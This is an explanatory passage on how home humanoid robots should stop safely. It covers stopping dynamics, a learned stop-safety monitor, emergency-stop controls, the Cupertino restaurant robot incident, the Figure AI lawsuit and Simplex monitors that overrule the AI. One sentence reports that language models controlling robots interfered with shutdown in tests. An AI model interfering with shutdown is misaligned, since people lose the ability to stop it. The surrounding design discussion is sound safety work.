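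Braking too hard is also dangerous. Suppose NEO's centre of mass is 84 centimetres high and its toes reach 12 centimetres in front of it (an invented figure). A rigid body of that shape tips forward if it slows by more than 9.81 × 12/84, or about 1.4 metres per second every second. From NEO's walking speed, it would need about one second and 70 centimetres to stop without tipping. A real robot can brake harder without falling by leaning back or taking another step, but both require its balancing software to work.

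The robot's stop seems to fit category 2 better than category 1, to which the paper tentatively compares it, because the robot needs power for as long as it stands. This matters to people nearby because a motor or software fault can still make the robot fall several minutes after it has stopped.

#### What happened when the connection failed

The team also interrupted communication while the robot was moving. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired connection to the network and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling.

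This result is encouraging because a lost connection is one of the most likely faults in a home with patchy Wi-Fi, but twelve trials are too few to show that falls are rare. The slowest trial took 1.3 seconds, slightly longer than the expected 0.49 to 1.19 seconds (the 192-millisecond limit plus the robot's stopping time), which suggests that the robot can take a little more than one second to stop. Ding and colleagues left false stops and the relation between speed and stopping distance to a later study.

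### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A robot that cannot stop safely from every position could at least avoid the unsafe ones. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to recognise these positions. Three members of the team, which came from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, also co-wrote the G1 timing study, which appeared five months later.

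The fallback controller in this study tries to bring the robot to a stand with both feet on the ground and its arms in a fixed position. For each state *x*, meaning the robot's position and movement at one moment, the authors define

*V*(*x*) is the probability that the robot reaches this stand within a time limit and stays safe on the way, if the fallback starts in state *x*.

The robot stays safe if it does not fall, hit anything it shouldn't or exceed its joint limits. Engineers call this a reach-avoid problem because the robot has to reach one set of states while avoiding another. A state counts as safely stoppable if *V*(*x*) is at least a chosen threshold.

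Whether a robot can stop safely depends on its fallback controller as well as its position. If a robot is leaning over a kitchen counter, a fallback that straightens it up at once might knock its elbow into a cupboard, while one that draws back the arm first might succeed. Improving the fallback therefore lets the robot stop safely from more states.

#### How the team trained the monitor

Nobody knows *V*(*x*) exactly for a robot with 29 joints, and making a real one fall thousands of times to find out would be expensive, so the team used a simulator. They recorded the robot carrying out its task, picked moments from the recording and started a simulated stop from each one. They labelled the starting state safe if the robot reached its stand without a fall or collision, and unsafe otherwise. They then trained a neural network to predict the labels.

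Most moments in a normal task are safe, so picking moments at random teaches the network little about the dangerous ones. After the first round of training, the team checked where the network made its largest errors. They recorded three more runs of the task, picked many moments from the difficult stretches and a few from the rest, and trained the network again. They repeated this 17 times.

In simulation, the monitor went from recognising 70.0% of unsafe states to 87.9%, and from 93.8% of safe states to 94.3%. By then the team had used 54 runs and 7,339 labelled states. Sampling all 54 runs evenly took 12,564 states, and the monitor then recognised 89.2% of the unsafe ones. The selective method therefore needed about 40% fewer simulated stops but was slightly less accurate.

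The paper also reports that its method beat even sampling with about the same number of states, 87.9% to 78.3%. This comparison is less convincing because the evenly sampled states came from only 30 runs, so some of the method's advantage may come from seeing more runs.

Most of the unsafe states in these tests involved the robot's upper body hitting something while its legs stayed still. The monitor rated ordinary walking as safe and gave warnings mainly while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The results are therefore more useful for understanding stops beside furniture than falls. They are still relevant to a kitchen, where a robot would spend much of its time reaching over counters and into cupboards.

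#### Results on a real robot and on other floors

The team then tested the monitor on five new runs of a real G1. It recognised 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. The team recorded the robot's states during the task and simulated the stops from there, so these percentages measure agreement with the simulator, not how often a real G1 would have stayed upright.

Sun and colleagues favor a monitor that errs toward false alarms, since missing an unsafe state can do far more harm. That reasoning holds for a robot mower, because a false stop only leaves some grass uncut. But a walking robot has a small risk of falling each time it stops. A monitor that misclassifies 30% of safe states as unsafe could trigger many unnecessary stops and so add to the danger it is supposed to reduce.

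The floor also affected how well a monitor recognised unsafe states. In simulation, the monitor recognised 88.8% of them under normal conditions but only 74.7% on high-friction floors. The tests varied one physical property at a time, and changes to the robot's joints and motors made almost no difference.

According to the paper, a robot's feet normally slip a little during a hard stop, which uses up some of the energy. On a floor with more grip, the feet stick and the robot tips over the edges of its feet. The monitor's training had not included this kind of fall. A robot that walks from kitchen tiles onto a rubber-backed mat could have the same problem within one step.

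#### Does 99% detection meet SIL 2?

Changing the threshold made the monitor more cautious or more permissive. At a cautious setting, it recognised 99.38% of unsafe states but only 62.05% of safe ones. It recognised about 94% of each at a middle setting, and 81.52% of unsafe states and 98.86% of safe ones at the most permissive setting.

Sun and colleagues argue that detecting over 99% of unsafe states meets the requirements of SIL 2. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade for safety functions, similar to a performance level. But according to IEEE, both scales depend on the number of dangerous failures per hour and on measures against design errors. A detection rate gives failures per hour only if one also knows how often the robot enters an unsafe state.

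For the main safety functions of industrial robots, IEEE gives SIL 2 and performance level d as alternative requirements, so level d can serve as a benchmark. It allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If a home robot entered an unsafe state once an hour, a monitor that misses 0.62% of these states would fail 6,200 times in a million hours. The robot could enter an unsafe state only about once every 6,200 hours to stay within the limit.

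This calculation counts every miss as a failure, although the monitor might catch the problem a moment later and nobody may need to stop the robot just then. The gap is far too large for those allowances to close. The percentage also leaves out hardware faults, and industrial robots at SIL 2 need a design that tolerates one such fault.

Ding and colleagues later concluded, more cautiously, that a learned monitor of this kind can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself provide the failure-rate argument needed for certification. The evidence better supports this view. The monitor is worth having as an extra safeguard, for example to make the robot step back from a counter before a problem develops, but a maker should not use it as the only protection against a fall.

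IEEE raises a more basic doubt about grading balance by failures per hour, because a robot can fall even when every part is working if someone pushes it too hard. IEEE considers a robot's success rate at a particular manoeuvre under particular conditions more informative, but there are no standard tests for this yet.

### Standing, kneeling, sitting or falling

The Siemens robots ended their stops standing, which is the quickest option and keeps them out of the way, but a fall would still release all 250 joules. A robot that will stay stopped for more than a moment should therefore lower itself toward the ground.

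The energy of a later fall depends on the height of the centre of mass. If NEO knelt and lowered its centre of mass from 84 to 50 centimetres, a fall from there would release about 150 joules. If it sat on the floor with its centre of mass at 30 centimetres, the figure would be about 90 joules. The kneeling and sitting heights are guesses, but getting down helps even if the robot then topples over. A well-designed robot may also stay seated without power, which would make the safe state passive rather than active.

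Agility Robotics, an American company, makes Digit, a humanoid robot that works in factories and warehouses. The company's *Built for the Real World* says that it once connected Digit to a safety controller outside the robot, and that Digit could fall if communication failed. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop that also works if communication is lost. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the controller's safety functions meet performance level d.

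Agility still kept these robots behind barriers because their movement and balance posed risks. Its new model, Digit 5, is supposed to work near people without barriers. According to the company's announcement, the robot watches for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or "assuming a seated position" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In the company's video, Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner.

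Kneeling before anything goes wrong is a good idea because the motors and software still work. The robot also signals when it is about to move, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). But a promotional video shows only that the manoeuvre can work. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, expects Digit 5 to ship in 2027. Agility designed it for industry and writes that homes will require far more advanced technology and more evidence of safety.

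Kneeling whenever someone is near would also make a home robot nearly useless, because it would rarely finish a chore such as washing the dishes. Tech Briefs reports a similar objection that humanoids are valuable for touching and handling things, so they shouldn't stop whenever people approach. It might be enough for the robot to slow down and keep both feet close to the floor while an adult walks past, and to kneel only when a child comes within reach.

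A robot needs power to lower itself safely, but its power supply may be what has failed. The lowest level on IEEE's scale of responses to a power loss or emergency stop is an immediate power cut. More capable robots brake their joints, curl up or plan a safe movement based on their surroundings, and some keep enough energy in reserve to do so after the main supply fails. The reserve need not be large. Running the motors at 1,000 watts for five seconds would take 1.4 watt-hours, less than 0.2% of NEO's 842 watt-hour battery. A small separate battery could supply that, but it would not help if a motor or the software had failed.

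#### Falling with less damage

A robot that can no longer avoid falling may still be able to reduce the damage. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several methods on motion energy, contact force and motor load. Letting every joint go slack was the worst on all three. The policy trained for falling had the lowest motion energy and contact force, but a slightly higher motor load because it used the motors to resist the fall.

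A general policy without special training caused higher contact forces and motor loads than holding a default pose, so a designer can't assume that an active response is always better than none.

*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) reports a similar result for the G1. A passive collapse produced the highest accelerations and joint forces, with several impacts above 400 newtons. These findings strengthen the case against cutting power in mid-stride, but they concern damage to the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) also focuses on the robot, distinguishing its fragile parts from those that can take a load.

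Movements that protect a falling robot may hurt a bystander. An arm thrust out to break the fall could hit a child, and a roll onto a padded hip could end on top of a dog. For people's safety, the direction of the fall matters more than how the robot lands. IEEE's most demanding level describes a robot that always positions itself so that it would fall away from anyone nearby if it lost power. That is possible with one person in front of the robot, but much harder with a parent on one side and a child on the other.

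#### A base that needs no balance

The simplest solution is a wide, heavy base with at least three wheels. If the power goes off, brakes can hold the wheels and the robot stays upright. If the centre of mass is 50 centimetres high and the base reaches 25 centimetres in front of it, the robot could slow at up to 4.9 metres per second squared without tipping, three and a half times the limit for the rigid humanoid in the earlier example. From 1.4 metres per second, it could stop in about 0.3 seconds and 20 centimetres.

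A wheeled robot can still tip if it brakes hard while holding a heavy load high, and its arms may drop when they lose power. It also can't climb stairs. But Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled machines, and the physics supports this. In a single-storey flat, legs seem to add little that would justify the risk of a fall.

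| End state | If the power then fails | Main danger to people | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Robot falls from full height | A later fault causes a fall | A brief stop |
| Kneeling | Robot may topple from a lower height | Knees come down on a foot or a pet | A person close by, with a clear floor |
| Sitting on the floor | Robot can stay put if its design allows | Robot needs space and time to get down | A long stop or a low battery |
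| Softened fall | Robot is already on the floor | Robot hits someone on the way down | When no other option is left |
| Standing on a wide wheeled base | Robot stays upright | Arms drop, or the base tips at a step | Homes where the robot stays on one floor |

A sensible sequence for a legged home robot would be to stop walking, stand, check the floor, lower itself to a sitting position and only then cut the power. If something is in the way, the robot should stay standing and warn people to keep clear.

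### Stairs, rugs, pets and children

Stairs make a fall much worse. A 30-kilogram robot that falls from the top of a flight 2.7 metres high releases about 1,000 joules in total, four times as much as a fall on a level floor. Someone on the stairs below has little room to get out of the way.

A robot on stairs may also have no safe position to stop in. It can't stand with its feet level if they are on different steps, and kneeling could send it over the edge. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) argues that a robot pushed towards stairs needs to see them and reach out with its arms early to stop its fall. Most existing methods rely only on the robot's sense of its own body. Until the newer approach has a track record in real homes, the safest choice is to keep legged robots off the stairs, or at least to let them climb only when nobody else is there.

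A rubber-backed rug can cause trouble by gripping the robot's foot, as in the high-friction test, and a loose one by sliding when the robot steps on it. In simulation, lowering the friction of the whole floor reduced the monitor's recognition of unsafe states only slightly, from 88.8% to 86.5%. The test did not cover a rug sliding under one foot, so a maker should test that separately. The robot could also slow down whenever its cameras detect a change of flooring.

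Pets often get in the way of a walking robot's feet. A robot that receives a stop command in mid-step still has to put its foot down, and a cat may be lying on the only spot that would keep the robot upright. The robot must then either step on the cat or risk falling. Walking more slowly and with shorter steps near animals makes this situation less likely. A large dog can also push the robot, possibly while the robot is stopping and is least stable.

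Children present several of these difficulties at once, because they may run towards the robot, hang on its arm or crawl behind it as it starts to sit. IEEE puts contact with children and other vulnerable people at the top of its scale of interactions, above contact with untrained adults. The Siemens team could limit the G1's route and guard its one open side, but a family cannot do that in a living room.

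Getting down is not always safer when a child is nearby. A robot that kneels while holding a pan of hot oil brings the pan within a toddler's reach, but if it stays standing, it could drop the pan from a greater height. If there is time, the robot should put the pan on the counter before it kneels.

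## Giving people a stop control they can find and use

Even a robot that can put down its pan and kneel safely needs someone to trigger that action when its sensors miss a danger. The person who notices the danger may be across the room with full hands, and may never have stopped the robot before. In one California restaurant, several adults struggled to stop a small entertainment robot standing in front of them.

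### The dancing robot in Cupertino

In March 2026, a video spread of a humanoid robot dancing beside a table at a Cupertino branch of Haidilao, a Chinese hot pot chain. The robot greeted and entertained customers but did not serve food. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the incident happened a few weeks before 18 March.

The video lasts about two minutes. In KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*, the robot waves its arms and kicks its legs, then moves too close to a table and slaps it, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee tries to pull it away and two more join in, but the robot keeps marching in place while they hold it. It eventually freezes mid-move. *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying* (Min, 2026) reports that staff also appeared to be trying to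 control it with a smartphone. Ngo describes one worker gripping the robot from behind while trying to open the control app, and all three ducking repeatedly to avoid its hands.

The video does not show how the dance began. An employee told The Mercury News, a local paper, that someone had accidentally chosen a more vigorous dance. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos* quotes the employee as saying that someone "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space" and that the damage was a few spilled sauces. ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) also blames human error, but it relies on The Mercury News, so it does not independently confirm the employee's account.

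Haidilao, however, told NBC News in a statement quoted by ThePrint that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". The company said the robot had been closer to the table than usual at a guest's request, and that the lack of space affected its movement. Both accounts could be true, since the robot may have started the wrong dance while too close to the table. Neither explains why it took three people to deal with a robot that was working normally.

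*Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California*, an AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, concludes from the staff's struggle that the robot malfunctioned or that they failed to control it. The struggle shows only that they failed to control it, because staff would also have to restrain a robot that was performing its programmed dance correctly if nobody could switch the dance off.

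The incident suggests several design faults. The fastest stop the staff knew about seems to have been in a phone app. The robot kept dancing while people held it, so either it could not detect that they were restraining it or its software was not designed to stop when they did. And if the employee is right, one mistaken selection was enough to start large, fast movements beside a table. Self-cleaning ovens are better designed in this respect because they take two touches to start and one to stop.

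Nobody has established whether the robot had an emergency stop. The American Bazaar says it was apparently an AgiBot X2 and suggests it may have had a kill switch that staff did not know how to use. TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn't go rogue*, a comment piece, also leaves the question open. The answer determines whether designers need to add a stop button or put the existing one where people will notice it and give staff some practice using it.

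We can't tell from the video whether the app worked, or how long the robot took to respond once someone pressed the right control. It's also unclear whether its motors were slack when it finally froze. A humanoid with slack motors would normally collapse, but the staff may still have been holding this one up.

The incident happened in a restaurant, where staff used the robot at work and could call on colleagues. A parent alone with a toddler would have a harder time stopping a robot. Haidilao said the robot was performing a preprogrammed routine, so the incident is not evidence about robots whose AI chooses their movements.

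### Seven ways to stop a product

The table compares the main controls. The times are rough estimates, not measurements, and assume an adult who is a few steps away and has already decided to act. Home humanoids have only just gone on sale, so little is known about how families stop them, and each maker should measure how long its own users take.

| Control | Who can use it | Rough time | How it fails | Does the signal pass through the AI or the internet? |
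|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | Anyone who can reach the product | 1 to 4 seconds | Out of reach, or behind moving arms | Neither, if it connects directly to the safety controller |
| Wireless button | Whoever carries it, or anyone if it is on a wall | 1 to 3 seconds | Lost, out of range or out of battery | Neither, if it has its own radio link |
| Phone app | Someone with the phone, the app and an account | 5 to 20 seconds | Locked phone, login screen, lost connection | Often the internet, sometimes the AI |
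| Spoken word | Anyone who can speak clearly enough | 1 to 2 seconds | Noise, an unfamiliar accent, a voice on television | Speech recognition, sometimes over the internet |
| Gesture | Anyone in view of the camera who can make it | 1 to 3 seconds | Darkness, a blocked view, a misread movement | Usually image recognition that learned from examples |
| Push against the arm | Anyone touching the robot who is strong enough | Under 1 second | Push too weak, or ordinary contact stops the robot | Neither, if the force sensors connect to the safety controller |
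| Plug or battery | Anyone who knows where it is and can get to it | 2 to 20 seconds | Plug behind a cupboard, battery under a cover, robot falls | Neither |

A phone app is a poor emergency stop. If it takes ten seconds to unlock the phone, open the app and find the right screen, a robot walking at NEO's listed speed of 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres before the user can stop it. Visitors and most young children also can't use the app. It is much more useful for hazards that develop slowly, such as an oven that someone left on before going to work.

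Pulling the plug stops an appliance with the least reliance on its own controls. A mobile robot runs on its battery while it is working, so unplugging its charger does not stop it. Removing the battery from a two-legged robot makes it fall, probably onto the person removing it.

People shout "stop" without having to learn it, and they can do so when their hands are full. The robot should therefore respond to the word from anyone, including a guest with an unfamiliar voice. A film on television may then stop it too. The maker could filter out recorded voices, but a filter that is too strict will also block a frightened child's shout. Loud music would also make a voice command less reliable at a performance like the one that went wrong in Cupertino.

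Pushing the robot to stop it is most useful when it has pinned someone against a counter and they can't reach a button. Sensors in the robot's joints can detect an unexpected force and stop the robot, and they can also trigger a protective stop without a deliberate push. But a trapped person may not be able to push hard, and the robot may need to back away slightly after stopping to release them.

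Gestures are the weakest option on their own. A raised palm might mean "stop", "wait" or "hello", and the camera must be facing the person. Gestures make sense as an additional control for people who cannot speak.

A home robot with strong arms should have at least a stop button on its body and a second one that works from outside the robot's reach. Voice control is worth adding because the user can try it while reaching for a button.

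### Keeping the AI out of the stop path

A stop button that only sends the AI a message is least dependable when the AI is causing the problem. If the father in the kitchen presses such a button, the AI's software may be frozen, or it may take two seconds to read the message because it is busy processing camera images. The AI may also interpret the message as a request to stop after delivering the pan. In tests, language models controlling robots have interfered with shutdown.

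A better design places a simple safety controller between the AI and the motors. In normal use, it lets the AI's movement commands through. When someone presses the button, it blocks those commands and starts the fallback controller. The safety controller can then signal to the AI that the robot has stopped, but the AI has no command to lift the block, which only a person can do through the reset.

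The wiring can make a stop button more reliable. In a common arrangement, a small current flows continuously through the button's circuit, and pressing the button stops the robot by interrupting it. A broken wire or loose connector also interrupts the current, so the robot stops if the wiring fails. If pressing the button had to create a current instead, a broken wire would go unnoticed until someone needed to stop the robot.

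On a two-legged robot, this separation can only be partial, because the balancing software has to keep running during the stop and may itself have been trained on simulated examples. The maker can still separate the AI that decides to carry the pan from the balancing software, so that a bad decision about the pan cannot delay the stop.

Voice control can work the same way. A small program that recognises only a few words, in the languages the household speaks, can signal the safety controller directly. If the robot's conversational AI interprets the command instead, it may take "stop" as a request to stop talking.

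An override such as "put the pan down" differs from a stop because it needs the AI to find the counter and plan the movement. The father should be able to try it, but he also needs the stop in case the robot misunderstands him. The maker should keep the two clearly separate, so that he never has to confirm a stop.

### When the wireless link drops

A wireless button that transmits only when pressed has a serious weakness, because it looks the same when its battery is flat. The usual remedy is for the button to send a short message many times a second to show that the link works. If the messages stop arriving, the robot stops.

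This also limits the delay when radio interference blocks the stop command itself. Suppose the button sends 20 messages a second and the robot stops after missing four in a row. When the father presses the button, it sends a stop command instead of its regular messages. The robot reacts at once if the command gets through, and otherwise begins stopping about 0.2 seconds after the last message it received.

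The number of missed messages that the robot tolerates is a compromise. If each message has a chance *p* of getting lost, independently of the others, and the button sends *N* messages an hour, the number of false stops an hour is roughly

*N* × (1 − *p*) × *p*ᵏ,

where *k* is the number of misses in a row that triggers a stop. At 20 messages a second, *N* is 72,000. With a 1% chance of loss, stopping after two misses would cause about seven false stops an hour, and no family would put up with that. Stopping after three would cause one every 14 hours, and after four, one every 1,400 hours.

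In real homes, messages tend to get lost in bursts, for example when the robot walks behind a refrigerator, so four misses in a row would be more common than this calculation suggests. The maker could have the robot wait longer before stopping, but at 1.4 metres per second every extra half second adds 70 centimetres of travel. A sensible compromise is to slow the robot down after two misses and stop it after four or five. The robot then travels less far before stopping if the link has failed, and a brief dropout causes only a short delay.

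If a robot loses its connection to the stop control, it should make the same controlled stop as when someone presses the button, rather than cutting its power. Trials at Siemens that interrupted the connection show that this can work on a two-legged robot, at least on a clear floor. When the connection returns, the robot should stay stopped until it is reset.

If the owner goes shopping with the button in a coat pocket, the robot will stop, as a robot that needs supervision should. A maker that wants the robot to work in an empty house needs another arrangement, such as a second button on the kitchen wall, and needs to justify separately why nobody has to be there to press it.

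A robot can keep running when it loses its internet connection if its stop buttons have their own radio link and no remote operator is steering it. If the only stop control away from the robot's body is a phone app that runs through the maker's server, the robot should stop when the connection drops, which is a good reason to avoid that design.

### Who can reach the button

Suppose a humanoid's arm and a person's arm are both about 70 centimetres long. Anyone who presses a button on the robot's chest has to stand where its hands can hit them. A button on the upper back is less exposed, but only while the robot faces away. If the robot turns at 90 degrees a second, a person directly behind it is in front of it two seconds later. The staff in Cupertino had to duck even though one of them was holding the robot from behind. A wireless or wall-mounted button avoids this problem and is most important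 when the robot is moving fast.

A button high on the robot's back may also be out of reach for a child or someone in a wheelchair. A button at the hip is easier for them to reach but harder for a tall person with a stiff back, and the robot may cover it when sitting on the floor. Two buttons at different heights would serve more people than one at a height in between.

Older people may have weak hands, poor eyesight or a tremor, so the button should be large, easy to press and recognisable by touch. Someone who has fallen may be unable to reach a button on the wall but could still press one on a wristband or pendant. The device should confirm that it has stopped with both a light for deaf users and a sound for blind users. People who cannot use their hands or speak may need a switch they can work with their head or foot, and the maker could provide a socket for a switch they already use.

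Children will press a stop button because it is big and red. They will also need it one day, so the maker should not make it childproof. The maker should protect the reset instead, possibly with a code, as on robot mowers.

Accidentally pressing the stop button does more harm on a two-legged robot, which may fall, than on a vacuum, which only leaves some dust on the floor. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a family bumps the button twice a week and each stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a two-legged robot fall. One family would see a fall about once a century, but 10,000 families would see about 100 a year in total.

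A raised collar around the button would prevent some accidental presses, but it could also prevent someone with stiff fingers or an oven glove on from pressing it. Requiring users to hold the button for three seconds would be worse, because the robot would keep moving during that time. It is better to put the button where people are less likely to brush against it, and to design the stop so that an accidental one does little harm.

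In a home with more than one robot, nobody should have to remember which button stops which machine in an emergency. The safer default is for every wireless button to stop every robot nearby, although a robot in the next room may then stop unnecessarily.

### The complaint against Figure

Commercial pressure can weaken a stop control long before a customer sees it, as a former employee alleges happened at Figure AI, a California company that makes humanoid robots.

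Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court on 21 November 2025. He claims it fired him days after he raised safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims are "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

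The complaint, as summarized in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. According to that summary, Gruendel then pushed for an emergency stop button to protect people working near the robots, and Figure at first cooperated but later more or less abandoned the effort.

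Mike Kalil's blog post on the lawsuit, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, lists an emergency-stop certification among the safety features that Figure allegedly removed or downgraded. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the law firm DDG, adds that Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop. All three accounts summarise the same complaint, so their agreement does not confirm Gruendel's allegations.

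A company can also drop the certification of a stop button and keep the button. Certification means that an assessor has checked the stop function against a standard, including how often it is likely to fail. A robot without it may still stop every time, but people outside the company have less reason to believe so. Outside assurance would matter a great deal for Figure 02, the robot in the complaint, which by Gruendel's calculations could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

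Even a certified stop button would probably not have protected the employee beside the refrigerator from the first punch, because a punch is over before anyone can press the button. It could have prevented a second punch. Protecting people from the first requires weaker arms, a barrier or distance, and the complaint alleges that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers.

No court has tested the claims at trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a 6 December profile of Figure's chief executive. A verdict might not settle whether the emergency stop was adequate. As DDG explains, one of the California laws in the case protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. Gruendel could win under that law without proving that the stop was inadequate, and Figure could win by showing that it fired him for other reasons.

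The complaint also provides little information about Figure's current robot. Figure AI announced in *F.02 Decommission* (2026) that it had retired the Figure 02, and its homes project now uses the Figure 03. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the chief executive says consumer sales will begin only after the company has proved the robot safe and reliable. Publishing an outside assessment of the robot's emergency stop would be a convincing part of that proof.

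### What the instructions should tell the owner

The words "emergency stop" on a product page don't tell a buyer what the robot will do when it is stopped. Universal Robots publishes which stop category its red button triggers, so a factory can plan for what the arm will do. A family needs the same information in plainer words. The manual should explain whether the robot will stand, sit or go limp after someone presses the button, whether it will keep hold of what it is carrying, and how to free a trapped hand.

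The owner of a robot with a wireless stop button needs to know the button's range, its battery life and what the robot does when the signal is lost. If the app has a stop function, the manual should state whether it works without the internet. A buyer who can't find these answers should ask for them before paying a deposit, since a maker that has designed the stop properly will already have written them down.

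Visitors will not read the manual, and few owners will remember it in an emergency. The button therefore has to be obvious on the robot, in a colour used nowhere else on it, and a costume or apron must not cover it. Set-up could also require that everyone old enough in the household press each stop control once while the robot moves slowly in an open space. This would take a few minutes and test both whether the controls work and whether people can use them. In Cupertino, it would have shown the staff, before any customers arrived, whether they had a faster way to stop the robot than the phone.

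## Deciding when the machine should stop itself

A stop button is no use when everyone is in another room, so the product also needs to stop automatically. Some triggers compare one measurement with a fixed limit. Others need software to predict whether the robot is about to fail at its task or hurt someone, which is much harder to get right.

### Seven triggers and what they miss

The simplest trigger is a limit on force, speed or temperature. A sensor measures motor current, wheel speed or oven temperature, and a switch or short program stops the product when the reading passes the limit. Such limits are easy to build and test. However, a force limit reacts only once a robot arm is touching someone, and an arm that moves slowly and pushes gently can still spill hot oil on a child.

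A distance sensor can trigger a stop before contact. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small wheeled rover that avoids hitting things by using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The software discards readings from more than half a metre off the ground, the rover's height. That suits a low rover in a corridor, but a home robot with arms would also have to detect a child leaning over the back of a sofa. Distance alone doesn't distinguish a person from a chair, so a robot that stops for anything nearby will stop often in a furnished room.

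The third trigger is a lost sensor or link. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial that draws heavily on aircraft, describes two checks. The monitor can watch for a regular "heartbeat" signal from each component, as with the wireless stop button, and it can test whether incoming readings fall within a reasonable range. Both checks would miss a camera that keeps sending the same plausible picture of an empty floor.

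Comparing two sensors can expose such a fault. If the camera shows a clear floor but the LiDAR measures something 40 centimetres away, the robot should slow down or stop, even though two readings aren't enough to determine which sensor is wrong. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different sensing methods or algorithms, because identical copies tend to share design faults. Even different sensors can share a blind spot. For example, both a camera and LiDAR may fail to detect a clean glass door.

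Software can detect an unfamiliar scene by measuring how far the current camera images and joint positions are from those in its training data. This method may stop the robot needlessly because of a new rug, and it may miss an ordinary mistake in a familiar kitchen. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector for general-purpose robots, argues that such robots meet new situations all the time and shouldn't treat each one as a failure.

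A score for how likely the robot is to fail its task is closer to what the owner cares about, but it doesn't measure danger. A robot may fail to fold a towel without harming anyone, or deliver a pan to the right counter and still brush against a child on the way.

The hardest trigger to detect is an instruction or situation that is dangerous in itself. The software must judge the danger from the wording of the request and its own interpretation of the scene. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI models detected anomalies in real time and changed the robots' plans. Such a model can miss dangers that depend on facts that are not in the request or the image. For example, "Bring me the bottle from under the sink" becomes dangerous if the bottle contains drain cleaner and the speaker is a four-year-old. This trigger seems to have the least evidence behind it, so a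 maker should also keep items like drain cleaner out of the robot's reach.

Better software can't replace a missing measurement. As Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out, an image may show an object's shape but leave its weight, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain. Heat is a similar problem. Suppose a camera can't distinguish a pan of hot oil from a pan of cold oil. If the monitor allows the robot to carry the cold pan nine times out of ten, it will allow the hot one just as often. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a general version of this limit:

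*a* + *b* + *d* ≥ 1,

where *a* is the chance of allowing an unsafe action, *b* is the chance of withholding a useful one, and *d* is how different the two situations look to the sensors, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). With *d* at 0 and *b* at 0.1, *a* is at least 0.9. A heat sensor aimed at the pan would help more than a larger AI model.

### A simple monitor that can overrule the AI

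In a Simplex design, a simple monitor watches a complex controller and can replace it with a fallback controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the idea to about 20 years earlier. *S3A* (2012) sums it up as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics. On a home robot, the sequence would be:

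1. The sensors send the robot's position, speed and surroundings to the AI and the monitor.
2. The AI proposes the next movement.
3. The monitor works out whether the fallback controller could still bring the robot to its safe state after that movement.
4. If it could, the movement goes to the motors. If not, the monitor disconnects the AI and the fallback controller takes over.
5. The AI regains control only when a release condition holds, for example after a person has reset the robot.

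Engineers certify the monitor and the fallback controller in advance, but need not certify the AI to the same standard.

The third step depends on which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe from then on. A fast robot one centimetre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it is no longer in a recoverable state. For a robot heading straight for an obstacle, the highest recoverable speed is

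*v* = √(2*sd*),

where *s* is how hard the robot can brake and *d* is its distance from the obstacle. A robot that slows by 2 metres per second every second can approach at no more than 1 metre per second when it is 25 centimetres away. The monitor has to switch a little earlier than that, because the robot keeps moving between checks. At ten checks a second, it covers another 10 centimetres, so the monitor should switch at 35 centimetres, plus a margin for any delay in the brakes.

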